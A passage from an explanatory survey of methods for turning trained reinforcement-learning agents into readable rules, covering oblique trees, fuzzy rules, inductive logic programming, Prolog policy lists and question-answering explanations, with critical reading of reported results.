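Extra levels can also harm control when fidelity barely falls, or even when it rises. On Mountain Car, where the agent must get a weak car out of a valley, going from five levels to six lowered fidelity only from 91.6 to 90.5 per cent, but the return fell from −68.8 to −81.7, where −100 means failure. In the antenna simulation, a two-level version had 70.4 per cent fidelity and a return of 10.88, close to the network's 11.08, while a six-level version had 80.2 per cent fidelity but a return of only 10.10. The simulation took a lot of computation, so this last difference may be based on few runs.

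One can also adjust the thresholds after seeing the rules. One procedure in the study moves each threshold up and down and keeps changes that raise the F1 score. On Mountain Car with five levels, this raised fidelity to 93.7 per cent but lengthened the explanation from 15.7 combinations to 18.7. Another procedure trains a new tree on the steps where the rules contradict each other. It halved the number of contradictions and reached 92.8 per cent fidelity without lengthening the explanation, so it seems the better choice for a reader.

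### Slanted boundaries and staircases

Some boundaries are hard to express however well one chooses the thresholds. Suppose the delivery robot counts an object as an obstacle if it would reach the object within two seconds. With a good battery, it then turns whenever

distance < 2 × speed

with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. Let speed range from 0 to 2 and distance from 0 to 4. On a chart with speed along the bottom and distance up the side, the boundary between turning and going forward runs diagonally from corner to corner. But a threshold on speed is a vertical line on this chart, and a threshold on distance is a horizontal one. Rules that test one measurement at a time can therefore only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With four equal intervals per measurement, a best possible list is:

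1. If speed is at least 0.5 and distance is below 1, turn.
2. Else if speed is at least 1 and distance is below 2, turn.
3. Else if speed is at least 1.5 and distance is below 3, turn.
4. Else forward.

The intervals divide the chart into 16 boxes, and the diagonal cuts four of them in half. The list gives the wrong action in half of each of these four boxes. For example, at 1.2 metres per second with an object 2.1 metres ahead, the robot turns but the list gives "forward". If all combinations of speed and distance are equally common, the list gives the wrong action in 4 × ½ × 1/16 = 12.5 per cent of cases. Using ten intervals per measurement reduces this to 5 per cent but requires ten lines. Reducing it to 0.5 per cent requires a hundred lines.

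Garrido-Merchán proves a general version of this for d measurements with B intervals each. Under mild conditions on the agent's boundaries and the states it visits, the best possible list's disagreement with the agent falls at least as fast as 1/B. For a straight slanted boundary and evenly spread states, it can't fall any faster. The number of boxes that the boundary crosses grows on the order of B to the power d − 1. With ten intervals per measurement, the boundary crosses roughly ten boxes for two measurements, a hundred for three and ten million for eight. His numerical checks for two, three and four measurements closely matched both rates. A list can be exact if the boundary runs along the thresholds, or if there are only finitely many states to separate.

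His abstract gives B to the power d − 1 as a minimum number of rules, but he counts boxes in the proof, and one rule can cover many boxes. Suppose the delivery robot also measures the temperature, which has no effect on when it turns. With ten intervals per measurement, the boundary crosses a hundred boxes, but the same ten rules still work because none of them has to include temperature. The exponent is right for unordered rules when the boundary depends on every measurement. The staircase then has on the order of B to the power d − 1 corners, each of which needs its own rule. The number of rules therefore depends on how many measurements the agent combines in one decision, which may be far fewer than it observes.

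Garrido-Merchán uses this theorem to explain why his lists earned a lower return than the network on LunarLander, which has eight measurements. That is plausible, but the theorem is about the best possible list, and his greedy search may not have found it. The theorem also can't explain why his lists did worse than decision trees on CartPole, because those trees also test one measurement at a time.

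He also proves that the loss of return shrinks to zero as B grows, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The loss is at most the disagreement rate times 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in one step. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 20,000R, so a disagreement rate of 5 per cent gives a bound of 1,000R, even though the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200R.

### Slanted conditions and formulas for actions

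Rules can represent a sloped boundary exactly, instead of approximating it in steps, if a condition can contain a weighted sum, such as "distance − 2 × speed < 0". The method in *ORCAID* learns such conditions. Each rule computes the action with a formula, so the action can vary smoothly within the region where the rule applies.

The method first records the agent and scales every continuous measurement to between 0 and 1. Agents spend much of their time in a few kinds of state, for example near the start, and a learner would fit those at the expense of the rest. The method therefore groups the visited states into clusters, picks cluster centres at random with equal probability, adds a little noise to them, and records the action the agent chooses in each resulting state. For Mountain Car, 4 clusters and 1,000 samples were enough. Half Cheetah, a simulated running animal with 17 measurements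 and six motors, took 6,000 clusters and 40,000 samples.

The next step is to grow a tree whose tests are weighted sums. To judge a possible split, the program fits a separate linear formula for the action on each side and calculates

error = (share of samples on the left × error on the left) + (share on the right × error on the right)

where the error on each side is the mean squared difference between the formula's action and the agent's. There are infinitely many slanted splits, so the program first tries many random ones, each passing through a few sampled states. If the best of these is still too inaccurate, an evolutionary search adjusts its weights. A branch stops growing when its formula is accurate enough, it has too few samples, or it reaches the maximum depth.

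Each final region keeps one linear formula per action. The program removes measurements from a formula if their weights are tiny or if dropping them hardly increases the error. It then merges pairs of neighbouring regions if one formula fits both well enough. A merged region is an OR of ANDs, which a standard logical procedure shortens. The whole process runs inside a DAgger loop.

For Mountain Car, this gives two rules built from three slanted conditions. If at least one of the three holds, the force is 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position. Otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is the car's velocity. Because x and v lie between 0 and 1, the first force is always positive and pushes the car right, while the second is always negative and pushes it left. These two rules perform as well as the original network.

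### Results on nine control tasks

The experiments compared this method with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist, whose rules test single measurements but output linear formulas. Every surrogate was trained in a DAgger loop. In each pair below, the first figure is the surrogate's reward as a percentage of the original agent's, and the second is its size, roughly the number of parameters in its conditions and formulas.

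| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 99%, 185 | 97%, 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 93%, 1,625 | 95%, 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 39%, 4,099 | 88%, 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 19 | 85%, 848 | 82%, 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 146 | 5%, 4,147 | 69%, 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80%, 457 | 56%, 3,328 | 81%, 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 95%, 2,384 | 101%, 2,761 |
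| Hopper | 89%, 720 | 17%, 4,238 | 86%, 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 47%, 6,032 | 85%, 7,500 |

Trees did worst on tasks that need small, continual corrections, most clearly on balancing two linked poles. Each leaf of a tree gives a constant action, and even a tree with a size of over 4,000 earned only 5 per cent of the agent's reward on this task. Cubist uses the same kind of conditions but replaces the constant actions with formulas. It earned 69 per cent, so much of the improvement probably comes from the formulas. On the other tasks, slanted conditions reduced the models' size more than they improved performance.

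Tests that removed one part of the method at a time support the same conclusion. Replacing the formulas with constant actions reduced the reward from 92 to 78 per cent on Pendulum and from 90 to 83 per cent on Swimmer. Leaving out DAgger made no difference on Pendulum but reduced the reward on Swimmer to 72 per cent. Leaving out merging hardly changed the rewards, but model size grew from 59 to 69 on Pendulum and from 62 to 78 on Swimmer. Merging therefore makes the models smaller, but it isn't the main reason they are small.

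The method did worst on Half Cheetah, keeping 78 per cent of the reward, although an appendix gives 84 per cent for a model of the same size. On Reacher, where the agent moves a jointed arm to a target, it kept 80 per cent. The results are most awkward for the method on Inverted Pendulum, where the agent balances a single pole. The appendix shows that Cubist with one rule, of size 4, earned 101 per cent of the agent's reward. A single linear formula was enough, and both methods did worse after dividing the states into regions. The table used a larger version of Cubist, which imitated the agent more closely but earned less.

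The sizes of 185 for the Mountain Car tree and 24 for the two rules exaggerate how much more there is to read in the tree. A decision tree's size is the number of leaves times the sum of the number of measurements and the depth, so even a tree for Inverted Pendulum with one test and two constant actions has a size of 10. The Mountain Car tree has only about 27 leaves, though that is still more to read than two rules. RuleFit, another rule learner in the comparison, had smaller models than the new ones on six of the nine tasks. They usually earned less reward, but on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, RuleFit kept 85 per cent of the reward with a size of 287.

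### Fuzzy rules

A sharp threshold makes behaviour jump. If the delivery robot drives at 1.5 metres per second above 20 per cent charge and at 0.5 below it, a tiny drop in charge can cut its speed by two thirds. *Fuzzy rules* avoid this by letting a condition be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "the battery is low" is fully true up to 10 per cent charge and becomes steadily less true until 30 per cent, where it is false. The degree to which "the battery is fine" is true is 1 minus the degree for "the battery is low". At 25 per cent charge, the battery is low to degree 0.25 and fine to degree 0.75, so the robot's speed is the weighted average 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.25 metres per second.

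A Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system is a fuzzy system in which the head of each rule is a linear formula instead of a constant. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) used one to imitate an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft with continuously adjustable engines. They recorded 5,000 states and actions, grouped the states into clusters and made one rule per cluster. For each measurement, a rule has a triangular function that is 1 at the cluster's centre and falls to 0 on either side. Multiplying these values over all eight measurements gives the rule's *firing strength*. The action is the average of all the rules' formulas, weighted by firing strength.

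With 16 rules, the system had a reported fidelity of 81.48 per cent, compared with 60.14 per cent for a decision tree with 16 leaves. It isn't clear what these percentages mean, because Araballi and colleagues don't define how close two actions must be to match under their measure, "action-matching accuracy". Two continuous values are almost never exactly equal, so the measure must allow some difference, and the percentages depend on how much.

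The mean squared errors of the fuzzy rules and the tree don't have this problem, and they are closer together, at 0.0053 and 0.0074. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.07 and 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1. A version of the fuzzy rules with bell-shaped functions had a lower error, 0.0037, but almost the same fidelity as the triangular one. The fuzzy rules imitate the agent better than the tree does, but the lead of 21 percentage points probably overstates the difference.

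Although the counts match, the 16 fuzzy rules also contain far more numbers than the 16-leaf tree. Each rule needs a centre and a width for each of the eight measurements, plus nine numbers for each of the two engine controls, which makes 34. The 16 rules therefore contain 544 numbers, while the tree has 15 thresholds and 32 action values.

Fidelity rose as the number of rules fell, from 81 per cent with 16 rules to 95.83 per cent with eight and 97.83 per cent with four. A small neural network trained on the same data reached 96.84 per cent. Araballi and colleagues conclude that the agent's strategy consists of a few dominant modes. That may be true, but 16 rules could in principle come close to the behaviour of four by repeating similar formulas, so their lower fidelity may come from how the program fits them. A test with a single formula would have shown whether the agent needs separate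 modes.

### Is a weighted sum still readable?

A weighted sum is easy to read when it represents something familiar. "Distance − 2 × speed < 0" means that the robot will reach the object within two seconds, and most people would find that clearer than ten rules that approximate the same boundary in steps. It also helps that both terms are in metres. Learned sums rarely have such a clear meaning, because their weights are chosen to reduce error. The weights also apply to measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a reader first has to convert each one back.

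Short sums can still be manageable. One condition that ORCAID learned for Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, is

−0.24y − 0.97 × angular velocity ≤ −0.60

where y is one coordinate of the pole's free end. This is a threshold on angular velocity that moves with y: the condition holds above 0.62 when y is 0 and above 0.37 when y is 1. If the rescaled velocity covers equal speeds in both directions, 0.5 means that the pole is at rest. So when y is in the middle of its range, the condition roughly means "the pole is turning in the positive direction". When y is 0 it requires a modest positive speed, and when y is 1 it also holds for a slow turn in the negative direction.

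This becomes harder with more terms. In the Swimmer task, the agent controls the two joints of a simulated body moving through fluid. One learned condition combines five measurements, and the formula for the first joint's torque combines seven. Based on the condition's two largest weights, the paper says it applies when the swimmer is folded and has a low upward speed, possibly during the stroke that drives it forward. The paper also describes the torque on both joints as positive. But if the second joint's angle is 0.8 and every other measurement is 0.5, the condition holds and the printed formula gives a torque of −0.74 for the first joint. Either the formula or its interpretation is wrong, and a reader would have to do the arithmetic to notice.

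The fuzzy rules have a similar problem because their printed versions leave out most of the calculation. One reads, in effect, "if the tilt is positive, set the main engine to −0.37 and the side engine to 0.02". The rule that actually runs depends on all eight measurements, uses linear formulas instead of these constants, and usually determines the action together with other rules. Another printed rule sets the side engine to −1.74, which is outside its permitted range. Araballi and colleagues describe this as a push to the right, but they describe a setting of +0.71 the same way. The printed rules are easy to read, but a person could not use them to work out what the surrogate will do.

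Parameter counts don't reflect how hard a condition is to check. By *ORCAID*'s measure, a condition with five weights is about as complex as a few single thresholds, but a person can check each threshold by looking at one measurement, while they have to calculate the weighted sum. *ORCAID* used language models to rate the readability of its rules and left a survey of people to future work, so it provides no direct evidence of how many terms a person can follow.

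## What do rules about objects and relations add?

The rules so far refer to a fixed list of facts or measurements, which becomes awkward when there are several things of the same kind. Suppose the delivery robot works in a building with three closed doors and four keys. If every key and door has its own predicate, the robot could need a separate rule for each pair of key and door, up to twelve in total. A fifth key could add three more.

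*First-order rules* avoid this by using variables, which can stand for any object:

go_to(K) ← key(K), door(D), closed(D), fits(K, D)

In words, the rule is that the robot moves towards any key that fits a closed door. "Closed" describes one object, while "fits" is a relation between two. The rule stays the same however many keys and doors there are, so it also works in a building the robot has never visited.

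To apply the rule, a program replaces the variables with actual objects and checks whether the conditions hold. N objects and v variables give up to N^v combinations, so seven objects and two variables give up to 49. If two keys fit closed doors, the rule allows the robot to go to either key but doesn't predict which. Predicting the choice would require another condition, such as "K is the nearest key".

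In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) use a similar rule for a grid game: pick up key X if it has the same colour as door Y and you are carrying nothing. The rule came from a five-by-five grid with one key and one door. They used it, with two others, to guide the training of new agents on larger grids. On an eight-by-eight grid with two or four keys, the guided agents earned more than twice the return of unguided ones. The colour condition is a little surprising because the colours always match when there is one key and one door, so the examples alone can't have shown that colour matters.

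### Inductive logic programming

*Inductive logic programming* is a family of methods for learning logical rules from examples. A learning task has three parts:

- background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules that the learner can take for granted
- a space of allowed rules, which sets the predicates that can appear in heads and bodies
- examples, which list what the learned rules must imply and what they must not imply.

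The learner searches the allowed rules for a set that, together with the background knowledge, gives the right result for every example. Such a set is called a *hypothesis*. Many hypotheses usually exist, including useless ones with a separate rule for every example, so some learners look for the shortest hypothesis.

For the delivery robot, each example describes a state, the action the robot took there, and the two actions it did not take. In the state with a low battery, an obstacle and no parcel, the rules must imply "charge" and must not imply "turn" or "forward". A hypothesis containing "charge if B and not C" and "turn if O" fails because both rules apply and the second implies a forbidden action. The learner therefore has to narrow the rule for turning. If the rules' bodies can use only B, O, C and their negations, the shortest hypothesis for all eight states is the unordered set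 of five rules and ten conditions from the first section.

### Learning rules from warehouse robots

Veronese and colleagues applied this procedure to trained agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. In one of their tasks, two simulated robots carry shelves to delivery points in a warehouse. The warehouse is an 11-by-10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are requested at any time. Each robot sees the seven-by-seven block of squares around it. It can move forward, turn left or right, or use a single action to pick up or put down a shelf. The robots get a reward only when one of them delivers a requested shelf.

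Veronese and colleagues first translate each recorded state into predicates, which they chose by hand. One predicate gives what the robot is carrying: nothing, a requested shelf or some other shelf. The others give the direction and distance, from 0 to 3, of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot.

The second step turns every recorded decision into an example of the form "this action and no other". A trace shows only what the agent did, so it contains no direct examples of wrong actions. Excluding the other three actions supplies them, but it also treats an equally good alternative as a mistake. Coppens and colleagues avoided this by labelling each state with a set of good actions.

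The third step runs ILASP, a program that searches for the hypothesis with the fewest conditions and heads. The background knowledge contains only the variables and their ranges. The allowed rules have an action as their head, and their bodies combine the predicates with comparisons such as "the distance is at most 1". One of the ten rules that ILASP learned for one robot is, with the names spelled out:

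forward ← carrying(nothing), requested_shelf(north, V), V ≤ 1

This rule means "go forward if you are carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf to the north, at most one square away". It makes sense only if "north" is the direction the robot is facing, and the rule can't express that condition because none of the predicates gives the robot's heading.

Another rule is harder to interpret. Under it, the robot loads if it is carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at distance 0 to the east and a requested shelf at distance 0 to the south. Veronese and colleagues explain that the robot should load when it is one square below a requested shelf, which doesn't match the printed conditions. More likely, the two distances locate a single shelf in the robot's own square. But the predicate has no variable for the shelf, so the rule can't require both distances to belong to the same one.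 Their predicates for a driving task avoid this problem by numbering each car, so a rule can require the same car to be close and in the same lane.

The rules also leave much behaviour unexplained. By one measure, the activation rate, they matched at most about 30 per cent of the robots' actions. The coarse predicates may be partly responsible. If a robot acted differently in two states that the predicates do not distinguish, no hypothesis of this kind can account for both examples.

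### Growing and editing a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán instead produces an ordered list of first-order rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. The list can be read as an explanation or run as a player. He tested the method on the key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states. The agent starts in the left of two rooms. It has to pick up a key there, open the door to the right room, and reach a goal inside. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step.

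The method begins by asking the trained network for its most probable action in every reachable state. It then grows the list greedily, as in sequential covering. The score of a candidate rule is its coverage times its precision, with more weight on states the network visits often. A rule can have up to three conditions, and its head can contain a variable:

move(D) ← direction_to(key, D)

Here D is whichever of up, down, left and right leads towards the key, so one rule replaces four. When several values fit, the program takes the first one it finds.

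The last stage tries to improve the list by adding a more specific rule, changing the order or deleting a rule. It keeps a change only if the return rises by at least a set margin. It can calculate the return exactly because the puzzle is small and its workings are known. The expected return from each state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them together gives the return of the whole list. The editing must eventually stop, because each accepted change adds at least the margin and the return has a maximum.

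One finished program begins as follows, in plain words:

1. If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
2. Else if you are on the key, the door is not open and the goal is in the other room, pick up the key.
3. Else if there is a path to the key, follow it.
4. Else if you are next to the door with the key, open the door.
5. Else if you have the key, go towards the door.

These lines read like a strategy a person might write. The rest are less tidy. The sixth has the agent pick something up whenever it is not next to the door, and the list ends with two default rules, the second of which can never apply.

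Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks until they had nearly mastered the puzzle and stopped another 15 early. For the well-trained networks, every list had six rules and earned the best possible return, 0.8122, before any editing. This was on average 0.038 more than the networks earned. For the networks stopped early, the unedited lists averaged about 0.60 and did worse than the network in ten of 15 cases. One or two edits repaired the weak lists. Fourteen of the 15 final lists reached the best possible return and the other reached 0.8108, although the abstract reports the best possible return for all of them.

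A language model can also propose the edits. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weak lists to Claude and asked it to find the fault. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition about the door, which left an agent without the key stuck beside the door. Its four edits all passed the test, and all three lists reached the best return. The blind search had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per list to reach the same return.

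### An edited program describes a different agent

For the networks stopped early, the edited programs matched them in only about 71 per cent of steps. Most of this mismatch existed before the editing, which raised disagreement with the network's most probable action from about 29 to 32 per cent. Garrido-Merchán himself calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful clone.

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes runs flat because it ignores a low battery while carrying a parcel. An editor might delete "and not C" from the first line of its list, leaving "if B, charge", and keep the change if the return rises. The edited list still matches the original robot in 92 of 100 steps, but the eight it gets wrong are those in which the robot carries on with a low battery. Someone who watched the robot drive past the charger and consulted the edited list would conclude that the robot had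 malfunctioned. Explaining the original robot therefore requires the unedited list, even if the edited one is a better policy.

### Transfer to grids of other sizes

Rules about relations should still work when the environment changes size. Garrido-Merchán tested this on DoorKey, a similar task on square grids. He trained 15 networks on an eight-by-eight grid and extracted five surrogates from each. He then ran the surrogates on six-by-six and sixteen-by-sixteen grids without further training.

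One surrogate was a Prolog list, and the other four were decision trees, two trained with CART and two with VIPER. For each training method, one tree used the same relational predicates as the list, such as "the agent is facing the door", and the other used tests on absolute coordinates, such as "the agent's column is at least 5". The returns below are averages over the middle half of the 15 repetitions, and the sizes are medians.

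| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog list | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| CART, relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

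The relational trees transferred just as well as the Prolog list, so the list's advantage over the coordinate trees comes from its vocabulary rather than the logic-program format. A relation such as "facing the door" keeps its meaning when the grid gets larger, unlike a coordinate such as "column 5".

The experiment doesn't show how much of the relational vocabulary was necessary. One of the predicates, nav, returns the next move on a shortest path to a chosen object, avoiding walls and the locked door. Garrido-Merchán programmed this search by hand, and it works on a grid of any size. So part of the skill that transferred was not learned from the agent. Testing another pair of trees with the objects' relative positions but without nav would have shown how much nav contributed.

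The relational trees also described the agent better than the list did, matching about 98.7 per cent of its actions on the training grid, compared with 90.7 per cent for the list. Garrido-Merchán argues that fidelity on the training grid is the wrong measure here, because the list transferred equally well. That argument is fair for a surrogate that will replace the network, but the difference of eight percentage points favours the trees as an explanation of it.

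The list is still easy to read. The program goes to the goal if there is a path, picks up the key when facing it, and opens the door when facing it. One printed version has a rule for opening the door with the key, followed immediately by a rule for opening it with or without the key. Deleting the first rule would not change the program's actions.

### The cost of supplying predicates

The short rule lists depend on someone having written the right predicates. The key-and-door program has only eight rules but is 133 lines long, and most of those lines define the predicates and how to find a path. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that his method can combine the predicates he supplies but can't invent a missing one. Without a predicate for "facing the door", the learner would have had to approximate it with the others.

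Some methods try to invent predicates automatically. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that play games using logical rules. For robots, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model proposes predicates and how the robot's actions change them. A program then trains a classifier to detect each predicate from recorded data, counts the predicate as consistent if the classifier's error falls below a threshold, and gives the language model feedback for its next proposals. These predicates are for planning. A low classifier error shows that a program can detect the predicate, but not that an existing agent's decisions depend on it.

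### Getting objects from pixels

Predicates about keys and doors also require a program that can find keys and doors. In a grid world the simulator supplies their positions, but a camera image contains only pixels. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduced *successive concept bottleneck agents*, which find objects in the last few frames, calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and then use those relations to choose an action. A person can inspect the output of each step.

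The original experiments took the objects' true positions from the game. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built the first version that starts from pixels, described in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. They trained an object detector without human labels, sorted the detected objects into types by similarity, and tracked them between frames. They then trained a neural network to act on the relations between the objects and extracted if-then rules from it. For each game, the table gives average scores over five episodes for the set-up whose rules did best with detected objects. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

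| Policy | Objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | true | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules | true | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network | detected | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | detected | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, extracting rules lowered the score by less than two points when the objects were correct. Replacing the true objects with detected ones lowered the network's score by 28 points, and extracting rules from that network lowered it by another 13, so most of the loss came from object detection. One Pong set-up with detected objects and rules did better, but the other three had negative scores, which means they lost to the computer opponent.

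A perception error can make a correct rule produce the wrong action. In the system of Grandien and colleagues, the relations of an object that the detector misses are set to zero, so a rule that tests whether the ball is close could apply because the ball wasn't detected. In a third game, Skiing, the detector misclassified many trees as the player, so a relation labeled as between the player and a flag could be between a tree and a flag.

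Perception errors can also distort the rules a learner finds. Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses one obstacle in ten. In every 100 steps, about two of the robot's 22 turns would then appear in the record as turns with nothing ahead. A learner might add a rule to explain them, and the reader would mistake a camera fault for a quirk of the robot.

Even with perfect detection, these rules compare relations between particular, numbered objects with thresholds. They contain no variables, so they are not first-order. Grandien and colleagues also say that there are too many rules to read easily, that their conditions are complex, and that several rules can apply at once and prescribe different actions.

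### Letting a language model name the features

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can help choose predicates. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a system in which the model takes example images and a short description of the task, then lists the features that matter for decisions. For a skiing game, these included the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The model then writes code to extract the features from images that another program has segmented.

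That code is too slow for training an agent, so iTRACE trains a small neural network to imitate it. The network is about 20,000 times faster. A decision tree then learns to choose actions based on the features. On three tasks, the trees performed almost as well as a neural network trained directly on the images.

The small network matched the code more than 95 per cent of the time for most of the yes-or-no features, but it would also copy any mistakes in the code, such as confusing a tree with the skier. Some labels in the examples given to the model were wrong. In one image the skier was labelled as decoration, and in another a stray segment was labelled as the skier. The extraction code still worked well enough to train a good policy, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes than the 2024 models used here. But an explanation is only as accurate as its feature names, and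 the experiments didn't check those against the games' true states.

### Learning what "left of" means

Even with correct objects, a rule can fail because the same relation can mean different things in different environments. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is useful only if the player is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the relevant position is the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. Earlier systems needed a person to write a new definition for each game.

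GRAIL learns the definitions of relations while the agent plays. For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, divided by the size of the screen, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Reward alone doesn't ensure that the learned relation matches the usual meaning of its name. The agent could learn to treat "left" as "right", and a printed rule such as "go right if you are left of the ladder" would then sound reasonable but be false.

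To discourage this, a language model first writes a rough general definition of each relation. Training then minimises

total loss = policy loss + weight × mismatch with the rough definition

where the weight can shrink as training goes on. If the weight is too large, the agent is stuck with a generic "left" that ignores platforms. If it is too small, the learned relation may lose its meaning.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the definitions in simplified games without enemies, where only the rules chose the actions. These agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written definitions. In Kangaroo, the learned "left of" was true in horizontal bands along the platforms. In Skiing, it was true in an area spreading diagonally above the flags, so the agent could start steering before reaching them.

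The rules have full control in Skiing, but in the full versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest they share it with a second neural network, so they account for only part of the agent's behaviour. The system reads the objects' positions from the game's memory rather than from the screen. Because a neural network now computes whether one object is "left of" another, a reader needs both the rule's wording and a map of the positions where the network treats "left of" as true to see when the rule applies.

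## How does a system answer "When do you do this?"

The delivery robot's three-line list contains the answer to "When do you turn?", but a reader has to combine two lines to get it. Hayes and Shah's 2017 system produces such answers directly, without needing a finished rule list, and most later methods either adapt it or try to fix its weaknesses. A programmer supplies predicates, each with a phrase such as "the battery is low", and the system records which predicates are true and what the robot does as it runs. Hayes and Shah tried the system on learned policies including tables of values and neural networks.

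A person asks by filling in a template, such as "When do you [action]?" or "What do you do when [condition]?" For a "when" question, the system sorts the recorded states into *target states*, in which the robot takes the action, and *non-target states*, in which it does not. The system then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true in every target state and false in every non-target state, and joins the phrases for those predicates into a sentence.

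### Boolean minimisation

Engineers faced the same search problem when designing circuits with as few parts as possible. The *Quine-McCluskey algorithm*, which the philosopher Willard Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey developed in the 1950s, solves it exactly. To answer "When do you turn?", the system writes each of the robot's states as three digits for B (battery low), O (obstacle) and C (carrying a parcel), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The robot turns in states 010, 011 and 111.

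1. Merge any two target states that differ in a single digit, and put a dash in its place. 010 and 011 give 01–, and 011 and 111 give –11.
2. Repeat this with the merged patterns until nothing more merges. Here 01– and –11 can't merge, because their dashes are in different places.
3. Choose the fewest patterns that cover all the target states. Only 01– covers 010 and only –11 covers 111, so the answer needs both.

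In words, the robot turns when there is an obstacle and the battery is not low, or when there is an obstacle and the robot is carrying a parcel. For "When do you charge?", the states 100 and 110 merge into 1–0, so the robot charges when its battery is low and it has no parcel. Asking about all three actions gives the five rules from the first section. Because these rules are unordered, each answer can be quoted without the others.

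The answer can be wrong when states are missing from the record. If the record contains no step with a low battery, an obstacle and no parcel, and the algorithm may count that state either way, it will count it as a turn, because all four obstacle states then merge into –1–. This gives the shorter answer "when there is an obstacle", which is wrong because the robot charges in the missing state. Counting every missing state as a non-target prevents this mistake but can cause another. If the record lacked 111 instead, the answer would be "when there is an obstacle and the battery is not low", which leaves out a case in which the robot does turn.

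### When two actions share a description

Boolean minimisation can only separate states that the predicates separate. If the programmer leaves out "carrying a parcel", the robot's eight states collapse into four descriptions:

| What is true | Forward | Turn | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| B and O | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a low battery and an obstacle, the robot now turns in two steps and charges in four, and nothing in the description accounts for the difference, so "When do you turn?" no longer has an exact answer. If every description under which the robot ever turns counts as a target, the answer is "when there is an obstacle", which is right in 22 of the 26 steps where it applies. If only descriptions under which it always turns count, the answer is "when there is an obstacle and the battery is not low", which is right in all 20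 steps where it applies but misses two of the robot's 22 turns.

Under the strict version, the system would have to answer that the robot never charges, because both descriptions under which it charges also cover steps where it does something else. The generous version gives "when the battery is low", which is right in 12 of 20 steps.

Methods based on Hayes and Shah's generally use the generous version and minimise separately for each action, so a state with a low battery and an obstacle fits the answers for both turning and charging. With worse predicates, there may be no answer at all. If "carrying a parcel" were the only predicate, the robot would turn both with and without a parcel. The shortest formula true in both cases is "true", so the system would have no conditions to report.

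A compromise is to give each description its most common action. Under the resulting rules, the robot charges whenever its battery is low, turns at obstacles when it isn't, and otherwise goes forward. These rules match 92 of 100 steps. To match more steps, someone has to supply the missing predicate.

### "What do you do when the battery is low?"

To answer the reverse question, "What do you do when this condition holds?", the system selects the recorded steps in which the condition holds and counts the actions. This needs no minimisation. The delivery robot's battery is low in 20 of 100 steps, and in those steps the robot charges 12 times, goes forward six times and turns twice. The system can list all three actions or report only the most common one.

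The robot charges in all 12 of the low-battery steps without a parcel and in none of the eight with one. The answer "usually charge" leaves out this pattern and could make the robot seem erratic. The percentages also depend on the robot's workload, not just its policy. If low-battery steps with a parcel became three times as common, the robot would go forward in 18 of the 36 low-battery steps and charge in 12. The most common action would change from charging to going forward, even though the robot would still do the same thing in every state.

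### Several agents at once

Both the questions and the computation are harder with teams of agents. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapted Hayes and Shah's method to teams. In its main example, a drone and two ground robots carry out a rescue. The drone needs one ground robot's help to rescue a victim, the two ground robots have to remove an obstacle together, and any of the three can fight a fire. Six predicates per robot record whether it has detected or completed each task.

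The original method, applied unchanged to the whole team, answered "When does the drone rescue the victim?" by saying that the drone does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the obstacle. This answer leaves out the help the drone needs and includes two tasks unrelated to the rescue. The algorithm searches for any short formula that separates the two groups of states, so the formula it finds can reflect a chance pattern in the record instead of a real requirement.

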